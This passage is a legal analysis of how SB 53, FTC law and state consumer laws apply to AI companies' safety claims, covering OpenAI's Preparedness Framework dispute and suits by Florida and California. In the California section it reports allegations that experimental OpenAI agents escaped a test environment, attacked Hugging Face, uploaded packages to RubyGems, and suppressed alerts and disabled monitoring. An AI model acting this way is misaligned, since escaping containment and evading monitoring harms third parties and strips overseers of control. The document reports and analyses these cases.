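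The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure of this, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

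OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the same row of the framework's table, in a column that describes the risks. OpenAI explains there that a model with both strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might escape the company's controls. Misalignment safeguards mainly address that danger, so it makes some sense to require them only when the danger exists.

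But the column that lists the required safeguards does not mention autonomy, though it does include other conditions, such as "for large-scale internal deployment". Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a model's lack of autonomous capability as one of the claims it can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that a model without autonomy must still go through the process, though it should pass more easily. At least one outsider read the clause roughly this way before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably".

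The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, but OpenAI's is plausible enough that it could be honest. OpenAI's statements that it had complied would therefore probably fall under SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The duty to comply with the framework has no such exception, so OpenAI could have broken the law by honestly misreading it.

SB 53 does not specify whose reading of an unclear framework counts, so a court would also have to decide that. California contract law resolves remaining uncertainty against the party that caused it, and applying that rule here would favor the state. OpenAI could reply that courts should not impose penalties for breaking an unclear rule. It could also dispute that the Preparedness Framework was its official framework under SB 53 in February 2026. If another document served that purpose, departing from the Preparedness Framework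 would not by itself violate the duty to comply.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Only the office can seek the penalty, so a court will not consider the question under SB 53 unless the office sues.

In November 2026, the Attorney General of California sued OpenAI, alleging that its experimental agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July and that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53. OpenAI had already discussed the attack in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, saying it was strengthening its monitoring and the security of its research environments.

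The attack also revived the argument about the disputed clause. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards for internal use. By then, though, OpenAI had a new official framework.

### How companies have loosened their commitments

OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and designated it as its SB 53 framework. The new framework does not contain the clause that caused the dispute. It describes a middle tier for cyber risks in much the same terms as the old "High" level, but does not require any particular misalignment safeguard for that tier. Instead, OpenAI says it implements "appropriate safety mitigations" and adapts them to each model "as appropriate".

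OpenAI says in the new framework that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But if the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose again today, the Midas Project would have trouble finding a sentence in it that OpenAI had violated.

SB 53 allows this kind of change. If the new framework replaced an earlier official one, OpenAI only had to publish it with a justification in time. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The attorney general might argue that the Preparedness Framework remains binding, because OpenAI writes in the new framework that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI has the stronger position, since it names only the new one as its framework under California law. *OpenAI is rewriting its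 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework too.

In an earlier revision, in April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of risk under its Preparedness Framework. It explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, and that it would deal with the problem through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalled that the first version's highest danger level for persuasion was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. He objected that society could not cope with such a model, even with warning.

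OpenAI changed its plan openly and gave a reason, so the change would not be promissory fraud unless OpenAI had never meant to track persuasion. SB 53 did not yet apply, but it would have required little more than OpenAI did. It would not have mattered under SB 53 whether Mowshowitz was right about the danger, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not include persuasion.

The same version of the framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. If the framework were binding under SB 53, OpenAI could lawfully lower its safeguards in this way, but not without announcing it.

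Gallagher reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important promise, its core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The change probably did not count as an amendment under SB 53, because shortly before the law took effect Anthropic had published a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it.

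A company can still break the law by lying about a voluntary framework, because SB 53's bans on false statements cover more than the official framework. If Anthropic told the public that its old pause commitment still applied, that would be as unlawful as lying about its official framework.

### Does the law reward weak plans?

Under SB 53, a company can be penalized for falling short of its own safety plan, so it can avoid that risk by promising little. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law as requiring companies to do little more than adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it. Gallagher expects an auditor would find that Anthropic complies with its official framework, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to follow.

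SB 53 sets some limits on how weak a plan can be. A framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks, and how it manages the internal use of its models. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each topic, and that approach can be to use its judgment.

Some supporters of the law see this freedom as a strength. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best safety practices. The California Assembly's committee analysis called the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. On this view, a weak framework is still useful because customers, journalists and legislators can see that it is weak and ask why.

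Competition also gives companies reasons to weaken their plans, with or without SB 53. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could force a costly slowdown. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. A $1 million penalty seems minor compared with that pressure. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote separate documents for legal compliance, which suggests they cared about what they could be held to.

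The objection is therefore largely right about the duty to comply, but less so about the bans on false statements. Under the bans, companies can still publish ambitious voluntary frameworks, but they must be truthful about whether they follow them. The bans alone, however, would not let the state penalize a company that openly abandons such a framework.

Legislators could close this gap by making every published safety commitment binding, but companies would then have a reason to publish fewer of them. Gallagher prefers common minimum standards, and agrees with Ball that legislators should not write the technical details. She points to financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and the SEC oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the goals and licenses private bodies to work out how to meet them. Under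 either system, a company could no longer reduce its legal risk just by promising less than its competitors.

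## Can the FTC and state consumer laws punish false safety claims?

Federal consumer law covers a false safety claim if a company uses it to sell a product, but the first offense usually costs the company nothing. The FTC can order the company to stop, and can collect heavy penalties if the company disobeys. State attorneys general can often seek penalties without a prior order, as Florida is now doing in a suit against OpenAI. Under federal or state law, Lab A's best defense is that its customers did not care whether outside experts had finished testing its model for biological weapons risk.

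### How the FTC decides that a claim is deceptive

The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. To prove deception, the FTC first determines what the company told people. This is easy with the original sentence, in which Lab A stated outright that the experts completed their tests. With the softer version, "Outside experts tested the model", the agency would have to show that readers took it to mean the tests were finished. The sentence's other, true meaning would not protect Lab A from liability, because a company is liable for a false meaning that reasonable readers could take from its claim.

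The FTC then asks whether the claim is material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers. The agency does not have to prove intent or show that the claim deceived a customer, so Lab A would be liable even if everyone who worked on the system card reasonably believed the backdated record.

A company must also have evidence for a factual claim before making it. Former FTC lawyer Michael Atleson explains in *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases* (2025) that the ban on deception covers claims made without a reasonable basis. How much evidence the FTC expects depends on the kind of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts in the field consider adequate. A company that claims to have a particular kind of evidence, such as completed outside tests, must have at least that evidence.

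This rule matters a great deal for claims about AI safety. Suppose Lab A had written, "Our model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon." The FTC would struggle to prove that false, because nobody has used the model to make one and the agency employs few people who could judge. But the agency would need to show only that Lab A lacked adequate evidence, and Lab A had cut short the tests that might have provided it. Later tests that supported the claim might persuade the FTC to drop the matter, but Lab A would still have lacked a basis for the claim when it made it.

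### Why the first offense is often free

Most FTC deception cases end in a settlement and an order, typically lasting 20 years, that bars the company from making similar claims. The FTC Act does not provide a civil penalty for an ordinary first offense. It does allow penalties against companies that knowingly break a specific FTC rule, but the FTC has no rule on AI safety claims.

Another exception covers a practice that the FTC has already found deceptive in a contested case, if the company knew that the practice was unlawful. The agency can establish this knowledge by sending companies a notice of its past decisions. In 2023 it sent hundreds of companies, mainly sellers of health products, a notice about making product claims without evidence. It could send a similar notice to AI developers. A developer that then published a baseless claim might owe a penalty for a first offense, though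 it would argue that past decisions about pills and diets gave it little notice of what the law requires of system cards.

Until 2021, the FTC could often seek the profits instead, by asking federal courts to order repayment under a provision of the FTC Act that mentions only injunctions. A lower court had ordered a payday lending business to pay $1.27 billion this way, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision does not authorize such awards. Before that decision, the FTC might have sued Lab A for much of the $60 million it earned from the early release.

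The FTC can still recover money for consumers by a slower route. It must first win an order in its own administrative proceeding, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The backdated record would help prove this. But the court can only compensate consumers for their losses, for example through refunds. Lab A's customers received a model that worked, so Lab A would probably keep most of the money.

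Disobeying an FTC order is much more expensive. In January 2025 the FTC set the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated a 2012 order about its privacy claims. So an order against Lab A would have some value even without a fine, because Lab A's next false claim could cost it much more.

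### Can the FTC enforce voluntary commitments?

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed at the White House to eight principles on AI. Their commitments included internal and external testing for a list of risks. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce these commitments, although press coverage emphasized that they were voluntary. On this view, a company can deceive consumers by breaking a promise it made to them, whether in a privacy policy, a blog post or a public forum, even if no law required the promise.

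The FTC has used this theory in numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programs for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over privacy assurances it had given users of Apple's Safari browser. The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code. But Google faced a civil penalty only because it was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case.

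These precedents support a case against a company that falsely claims to be keeping a commitment. A business that advertised Privacy Shield membership after its certification had lapsed misstated a present fact. An AI company would do the same if it wrote, "We carry out the external testing we agreed to at the White House," after it had stopped. The precedents give much less support to a case against a company that sincerely made a promise and later openly dropped it.

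Vague wording is another obstacle. The article conceded that words such as "prioritizing" left "wiggle room" in the commitments, but replied that the FTC judges the overall message an ordinary consumer receives, not how a contracts lawyer could read it. That helps when the overall message is definite, but a statement that a company is "prioritizing" research on risks gives a reader no particular idea of what it will do. The article also acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases settled, so courts have had few chances to reject the theory or set its limits.

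Privacy promises also differ from claims about weapons testing. People who read a privacy promise are deciding whether to hand over their own data, so it obviously matters to them whether the promise is true.

### Do customers care about laboratory tests?

The FTC would presume that Lab A's claim was material, but Lab A could try to rebut the presumption with evidence, such as a survey showing that hardly any of its users had heard of the tests and that few of those who had would have canceled their subscriptions if they had learned the truth.

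The FTC could answer that some customers do care. A university that gives thousands of students access to the model may ask about weapons testing before it signs a contract, and so may a drug company whose scientists work with dangerous pathogens. The FTC protects business customers as well as individuals. All four AI cases that Atleson discusses involved products sold to businesses, although he notes that the agency has tended to focus on harm to small and medium-sized ones.

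People also care about how companies make things, even when it doesn't affect them as users. The FTC treats a false "Made in USA" claim as deceptive because some shoppers want to buy American. In 2024 the retailer Williams-Sonoma agreed to pay $3.175 million for violating an earlier order about such claims. Similarly, some people would rather not give money to an AI company that takes chances with biological weapons.

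The comparison is strongest if Lab A put its claim where customers would see it. Companies print "Made in USA" on labels because it helps them sell, and if Lab A announced completed tests at launch, it would struggle to argue that customers didn't care about them. The FTC would have a harder case if the claim appeared only on page 90 of a system card. It would then need evidence from particular customers, most likely businesses, that had read the card or asked about the tests.

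### The FTC's cases on AI claims

The FTC brought at least 13 cases between 2023 and August 2025 over allegedly deceptive claims about AI or other automated tools, by Atleson's count. One was against Workado, which advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was more than 98% accurate across all types of text. According to the FTC, the tool was right only about 53% of the time in tests on nonacademic text. In a settlement announced in April 2025, Workado agreed to restrictions on its future claims and to notify its customers, but it did not have to pay a fine.

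The FTC's case against IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, is closer to Lab A's. The agency alleged in December 2024 that IntelliVision had claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces when it had used images of only about 100,000 people. It also alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that the software was free of gender and racial bias. IntelliVision settled, also without paying a fine.

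Both cases involved testable claims. A customer or the FTC could have measured the real accuracy of Workado's tool by running a few hundred texts through it. The FTC could not check a claim about catastrophic risk this way. A model might answer a thousand dangerous questions harmlessly and still help a determined expert on the next, and specialists disagree about how much a given answer would help. The customer who buys a bad text detector also suffers the harm personally, for example by wrongly accusing a writer, while the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model.

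Lab A, however, claimed that certain people had finished certain tests by a certain date. Like IntelliVision's claim about its training images, this is a claim about how the company developed its product, not about how dangerous the model was. The FTC could disprove it by interviewing the experts and comparing Lab A's records with theirs. That would be easier than disproving Workado's claim, because nobody would have to test the model. Proving that Lab A's claim was material would be harder than proving that it was false.

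### Would the present FTC bring such a case?

The FTC has traditionally seen AI safety as a matter of fraud, privacy and similar harms. Even under Lina Khan, who was chair until January 2025 and favored strong enforcement against technology companies, FTC staff wrote in a post on AI that "speculation about human extinction is well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns".

Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, had supported the four cases Atleson discusses. In an earlier case against a company that sold what it called a robot lawyer, he said businesses that use AI hype to cheat people "should expect a knock on the door". But the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to get rid of investigations and orders based on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

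In December 2025 the FTC followed that direction by canceling its 2024 order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. The FTC had alleged that customers could use the tool to produce fake product reviews, and the order barred Rytr from offering any service that generated reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, had dissented. In canceling the order, the FTC concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened innovation.

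We can infer little from the Rytr reversal about how the FTC would treat Lab A. The order against Rytr rested on what customers might do with its tool, not on any false statement Rytr had made to them. Before the reversal, Atleson presumed that straightforward deceptive marketing cases would fall outside the Action Plan's direction.

The current FTC could therefore sue Lab A without contradicting itself, especially if a whistleblower gave it the backdated record. It would be much less likely to challenge a company's judgment that a model posed little risk. It would have to argue with the company's scientists about biological weapons, and the company would call the case the kind of burden the White House wanted to remove.

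### Florida's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general can act when the FTC does not. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's reading of federal law, so its test for deception is much like the FTC's. But the Act also provides civil penalties for a first offense.

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. Most of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns harm to ChatGPT's users. Uthmeier alleges that the chatbot encouraged suicides, advised killers and made teenagers dependent on it. In a deception count against both OpenAI and Altman, he also alleges that they falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, including by describing safety as a core part of OpenAI's mission, and falsely claimed that the chatbot "goes through adequate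 safety testing".

The testing allegations resemble the story of Lab A. According to Uthmeier, OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google planned to release a new model that spring, and moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before. He alleges that OpenAI then spent one week on an evaluation that should have taken months, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The complaint quotes an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

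Florida would still have to prove all this, and much of the complaint's account comes from press reports. The state would also have to identify what OpenAI told consumers about the tests. The complaint's passages on GPT-4o describe what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required, but they do not cite an advertisement or announcement about how that model was tested. If OpenAI never told consumers how thorough the tests were, Florida may have a better claim that OpenAI released the model carelessly than that it lied about the tests.

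A court could easily dismiss the statement that safety is "core to our mission" as puffery. OpenAI's assurance to parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is more specific, so a court can examine which protections were on by default and how well they worked. But OpenAI could argue that "helps" promised only some protection.

As background, Uthmeier makes a more precise allegation that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the danger that advanced AI might turn against humanity, but gave the team only 1–2%. Those numbers would be easy to check against OpenAI's records, but the 20% was a promise about the future, and it would be difficult to find many people who subscribed to ChatGPT because of it. Uthmeier does not include the promise in his list of deceptive statements.

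### Fraud, penalties and Altman's liability

The complaint also brings a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation against OpenAI alone, based on the assurances about teenagers and the company's mission. Fraud is harder to prove than deception. In Florida, a plaintiff generally must show that the speaker knew a statement was false and meant people to act on it, and that somebody relied on it and was harmed as a result. Uthmeier alleges that consumers chose ChatGPT because they believed it was safe, and that minors came to harm. But he alleges only that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, and proof that it should have known would not normally be enough for fraud.

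It would be enough for a civil penalty under the deceptive practices law, which allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation and counts a violation as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The complaint does not propose a way to count violations, so the possible total is as uncertain as under SB 53. A $10,000 penalty for each published sentence would be trivial to OpenAI, but a separate penalty for each of a million Florida readers would bring the maximum to $10 billion.

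The case against Altman personally depends on what he did. A Florida appeals court held in *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008) that an individual can be liable under the deceptive practices law for directly taking part in a company's wrongdoing. Uthmeier alleges that Altman did so by choosing ChatGPT's features, approving the company's conduct and overruling the safety staff. The last allegation is the most concrete, but a chief executive who shortens a test has not necessarily deceived anyone about it. To hold Altman liable for deception about the tests, Florida would need to connect him to a false statement, for instance by showing that he approved an announcement he knew was wrong.

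### OpenAI's response and where the case stands

On the day Florida sued, OpenAI said it had "industry leading protections and policies" for minors, including parental controls and a tool that predicts users' ages, and that it was "committed to getting this right" (Law360, *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*, 2026). The statement responds more directly to the allegations about teenagers than to those about testing.

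WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon. The federal court sent the case back to state court in September because it found that it had no jurisdiction over claims under state consumer law, even though some of them relied on violations of a federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

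On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy while the case continues, bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. An order against false claims would be a normal remedy in a deception case, but a halt to development goes far beyond correcting what OpenAI tells consumers.

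OpenAI responded that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that it wanted to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide policies (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the case as undecided, with the injunction request as its latest event.

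Other states have followed Florida. In October 2026 eight states, including Arizona, sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws, accusing it of harming children and deceiving adults in pursuit of profit, according to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026). California sued separately in November, partly under its Unfair Competition Law. Florida and the eight states emphasize harm to ChatGPT's own users, which makes materiality easier to prove because parents care whether a chatbot is safe for their children. Their cases could therefore succeed without a court deciding whether a customer would care about a weapons test.

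## What does California's lawsuit against OpenAI test?

California's suit tests whether a state can use broad laws that long predate modern AI to hold a company to its public statements about internal testing. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies while assuring people that it kept its experimental models contained and closely watched. The state must show what OpenAI said, but it doesn't have to prove that any customer lost money. OpenAI can argue that the First Amendment protects some of its statements. Part of the case concerns the testing itself, and the state could win that part without proving that any statement was false.

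### What California alleges

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI's business arm and the nonprofit foundation that controls it. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to state figures reported in EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). Hugging Face estimates that the intrusion into its systems lasted about two and a half days.

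In the complaint, California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests "under strict control and with constant oversight" (the state's summary, not a quotation from OpenAI). But the state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. The state also alleges that agents uploaded thousands of software packages to RubyGems, a public code library, in May and June. If OpenAI's staff knew about the uploads at the time, the company could hardly have kept promising tight control in good faith.

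The state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure does not prove that OpenAI lied, because it may combine trivial incidents with serious ones, and deception depends on how many incidents OpenAI knew about when it gave its assurances.

Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide the details. Around the end of September, his office served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He alleges that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).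 Failing to answer a subpoena is not the same as deceiving consumers, but the lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records, because each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing agents that depart from its instructions. He also said the company had shared information with Bonta's office and would keep doing so.

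Most of that reply concerns what OpenAI did after July, not whether its earlier assurances were true. OpenAI may defend those assurances better by pointing to its own caveats. In February it wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that it monitored internal use of that model only after the fact, so a careful reader would not have expected constant oversight. Bonta could answer that a caveat in a technical document does not correct a broader promise made elsewhere. According to Boone, Bonta also notes that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure would help the state only if the weakness already existed when OpenAI described its monitoring as robust.

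### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

The complaint's caption names two California laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice violates the law if it fits any one of those three words. The law protects consumers as well as competitors.

A practice is "fraudulent" under this law if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The attorney general does not have to prove the knowledge, reliance or loss that an ordinary fraud claim requires, so an honest belief in the backdated record would probably not protect Lab A from liability here either. The *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* (2025) warns companies against claiming without basis that an AI system is accurate, free from bias or up to industry standards.

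"Unfair" is a looser term, and a company can be unfair without saying anything false. The advisory applies it to uses of AI that offend public policy, cause substantial injury, or do harm that outweighs their usefulness. California courts have used several standards for unfairness in consumer cases without settling on one, so it is hard to predict how a judge would treat dangerous testing. Bonta could argue that OpenAI benefited from the tests while exposing strangers on the internet to the risk. OpenAI could reply that a developer has to test a model's most dangerous abilities to learn which safeguards the public version needs.

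The word "unlawful" lets the attorney general sue a business for violating almost any other federal, state or local law. Two candidates are SB 53 and California's false advertising law, which covers statements that a business should have known were untrue or misleading.

### Does the state rely on SB 53?

The complaint's caption and introduction don't mention SB 53. EconoTimes lists only unfair competition and public nuisance as claims, and reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation, the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta therefore does not seem to be asking for SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million, but his detailed claims could still cite SB 53 as one of the laws that made OpenAI's conduct unlawful.

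He had some reasons to leave it out. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53's duty to report safety incidents did not cover the attack, because it applies only to incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, published in May, contains few promises specific enough to break.

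SB 53's ban on false statements fits better. The catastrophic risks it covers include a model escaping its developer's control, so an assurance about containment is arguably a statement about how OpenAI manages that risk. But if Bonta used that ban, OpenAI could invoke the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. He avoids that argument by showing that the assurances were "fraudulent" in the looser sense.

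### What a false assurance could cost

The maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation is 1/400 of SB 53's, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law has no rule for counting them, so courts choose a method that suits the facts. In *Jayhill*, the encyclopedia case described earlier, the court counted the people to whom the sellers had made false claims. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. It counted misleading written materials the company had circulated, such as brochures and instructions. In a 2017 case against the online retailer Overstock over misleading price comparisons, the courts counted violations by the day, and the penalties totaled $6.8 million.

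If 10,000 people read Lab A's system card, counting each reader as a violation would make the maximum penalty $25 million, while counting each document would make it $2,500. Counting readers is more plausible here than under SB 53, because courts have already done it with a $2,500 maximum per violation. By that method, OpenAI could owe up to $250 million for a single misleading page with 100,000 readers in California. But a judge could set a much lower penalty after weighing how serious, persistent and deliberate the violations were and how much the company could afford.

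Unlike SB 53, the Unfair Competition Law also provides for injunctions. Since 2024, another state law has let the attorney general seek disgorgement in these cases, and Boone reports that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Those profits may be hard to identify because OpenAI was testing experimental models, not selling them. Bonta would have to show that the company earned more because customers trusted its assurances or because careless testing brought a product to market sooner. Lab A's $60 million from its early release would be easier to trace.

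### Public nuisance

The other law in the caption, section 3494 of California's Civil Code, lets authorized officials abate a public nuisance. A nuisance is a condition that harms people's health or interferes with their use of property, such as factory smoke that fills the surrounding streets. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, and courts require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable. To abate a nuisance, a judge can order the responsible company to stop the activity, repair the problem or pay for the repair, but abatement does not compensate anyone for past losses.

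California has used this law over dangerous products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in homes built before 1951. They were liable because they or their predecessors had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous, not simply because they had made it. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

Bonta applies the idea to the internet, arguing that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who depends on a connected computer and that these people should not have to pay to protect themselves from it. OpenAI could respond that the attack ended in July and that it has since strengthened its safeguards, so there is nothing left to abate. The 80 incidents would help Bonta counter this, because they suggest a continuing problem. Some courts have been wary of extending nuisance law this far. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme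 court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids, partly because it did not want judges to regulate products through nuisance suits.

A nuisance claim would work poorly against a lie like Lab A's. The state would have to prove that the model itself threatened a considerable number of people, and the tests that might have shown this were never completed. In the OpenAI case, however, a judge could issue an abatement order requiring the company to change how it runs its tests, which a penalty for a false statement would not do directly.

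### Nike's factories and the free-speech defense

The First Amendment may be OpenAI's best defense to the deception claim, and California's leading case on the question is Kasky v. Nike. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of using Asian factories that underpaid and mistreated their workers. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the workers earned at least the legal minimum wage and that the factories followed health and safety rules. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued under the Unfair Competition Law and alleged that such statements were false.

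Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate. If so, the state would have had much less power to punish its mistakes. A state can ban false or misleading commercial speech even if the speaker made an honest error, but to punish falsehoods in public debate, it generally has to prove something more, such as an intent to defraud. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals because falsity alone did not remove a statement's protection.

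In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike's statements were commercial speech, based on the speaker, the audience, and the content. Nike sold shoes and was making factual claims about its own operations to buyers or to people who might influence them, such as reporters. The majority reasoned that a company can readily check such facts, and that its desire for profit will keep it speaking even if it may be liable for errors.

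That reasoning applies closely to a statement about how a company tested an AI model, because OpenAI is in a far better position than any customer to know who was watching an experiment and what they saw. A statement outside an advertisement, such as in a blog post or system card, could also count if the company meant it to reach customers or the journalists they read.

A later decision, *Serova v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2022), would help the state against a company like Lab A. The same court held that promotional claims about who sang on a posthumous Michael Jackson album were commercial speech, even though Sony said it had no personal knowledge of who the singer was. Lab A therefore could not gain much First Amendment protection by showing that its writers had trusted a false record.

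OpenAI could still argue that its case differs from Nike's. Bonta accuses it of "misleading statements to consumers and the public", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), and the company could more easily defend what it told the general public. AI companies often write about safety for legislators and researchers, and whether anyone can control advanced AI is a political question. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because those reports were not commercial speech. But the reports would have revealed the companies' opinions on contested subjects, whereas a statement such as "Our staff monitored this test throughout" is a factual claim about one company's work.

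*Kasky* is also open to challenge. The dissenting judges thought it unfair that Nike's critics could make honest mistakes in the debate while Nike could not. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the free-speech question. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, wanted to decide it and thought Nike would probably win. He was troubled that California let people sue even if they had suffered no harm themselves. California's voters changed that rule in 2004, and Bonta is suing as a public official, so this objection has less force against his case. The U.S. Supreme Court could still consider the rest of Breyer's argument if OpenAI lost in California and appealed.

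If Bonta proved that OpenAI's executives knew the monitoring had failed and meant to mislead customers, the company would have little defense, even if it persuaded a court that its assurances were not commercial speech. The First Amendment does not protect such fraud. It would also do little to protect OpenAI from the claims that its testing was unfair or a public nuisance, because those claims concern what the company did rather than what it said.

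### The nonprofits' suit against AI development

On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in the same court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on the same statute as Bonta's suit but nearly reverses his argument. Bonta accuses OpenAI of falsely reassuring people, while the nonprofits, which include the consumer group Public Citizen, treat the companies' most alarming statements as true and use them as evidence.

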